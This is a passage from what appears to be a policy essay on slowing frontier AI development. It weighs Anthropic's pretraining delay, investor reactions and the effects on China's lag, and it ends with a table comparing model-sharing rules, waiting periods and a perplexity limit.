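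A voluntary sharing rule depends on trust, and so far each lab has mostly set its own terms. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi is skeptical of leading by example, because Anthropic has to stay in the race to set an example and its standards are "woefully inadequate".

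Investors seem untroubled by short delays. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day, which may explain some of the rise. A limit that lasted years would trouble investors more, because they are paying for models that developers haven't built yet.

Direct limits also give less away to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They follow it by distilling American models, reading published ideas and copying efficient methods that Americans have already tested. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American labs' computing or methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If labs instead held finished models back for six more months, Chinese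 labs would have six months' less work to copy, and the gap might hardly change. But this wouldn't be a slowdown, because AI inside the American companies would keep improving. Total research transparency in America alone would give Chinese labs much more to follow.

The table compares these proposals with a release mandate that allows no exclusive period.

| Rule | What developers share, and with whom | Effect on the race | Effect on investment | What leaks |
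|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release mandate | Weights, code and training details, with everyone | Removes most of the profit from leading, but not the prestige or military value | Removes most private money for frontier models | Everything, including to criminals and foreign labs |
| Total research transparency | Methods and experiments, with everyone | Weakens the race for algorithms but not for chips | Probably a moderate loss, since each company still sells its own model | About two-thirds of algorithmic progress |
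| Internal model transparency | Use of their best models, with rival labs | Weakens the race to automate research, but may speed up the field at first | Small | Answers that rivals could use for distillation |
| Analog models | A copy with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters, with everyone | Almost none | Almost none | The architecture and some training methods |
| Antitrust trade | Capable open-weight models on a schedule, with everyone | Little, since labs can decline | Small | Weights close to what is already free |
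| Full release after a year | Weights, code and training details, with everyone | Little | Small | Out-of-date weights and some methods |
| 60 to 90 days' wait before internal use | Nothing | Slows the automation of research, if inspectors can check it | Small | Nothing new |
| Limit on perplexity | Test scores, with other labs or the public | Holds back pretraining while it lasts, and may push labs toward reinforcement learning | Delays income from later models | Saved-up methods, if someone steals them |
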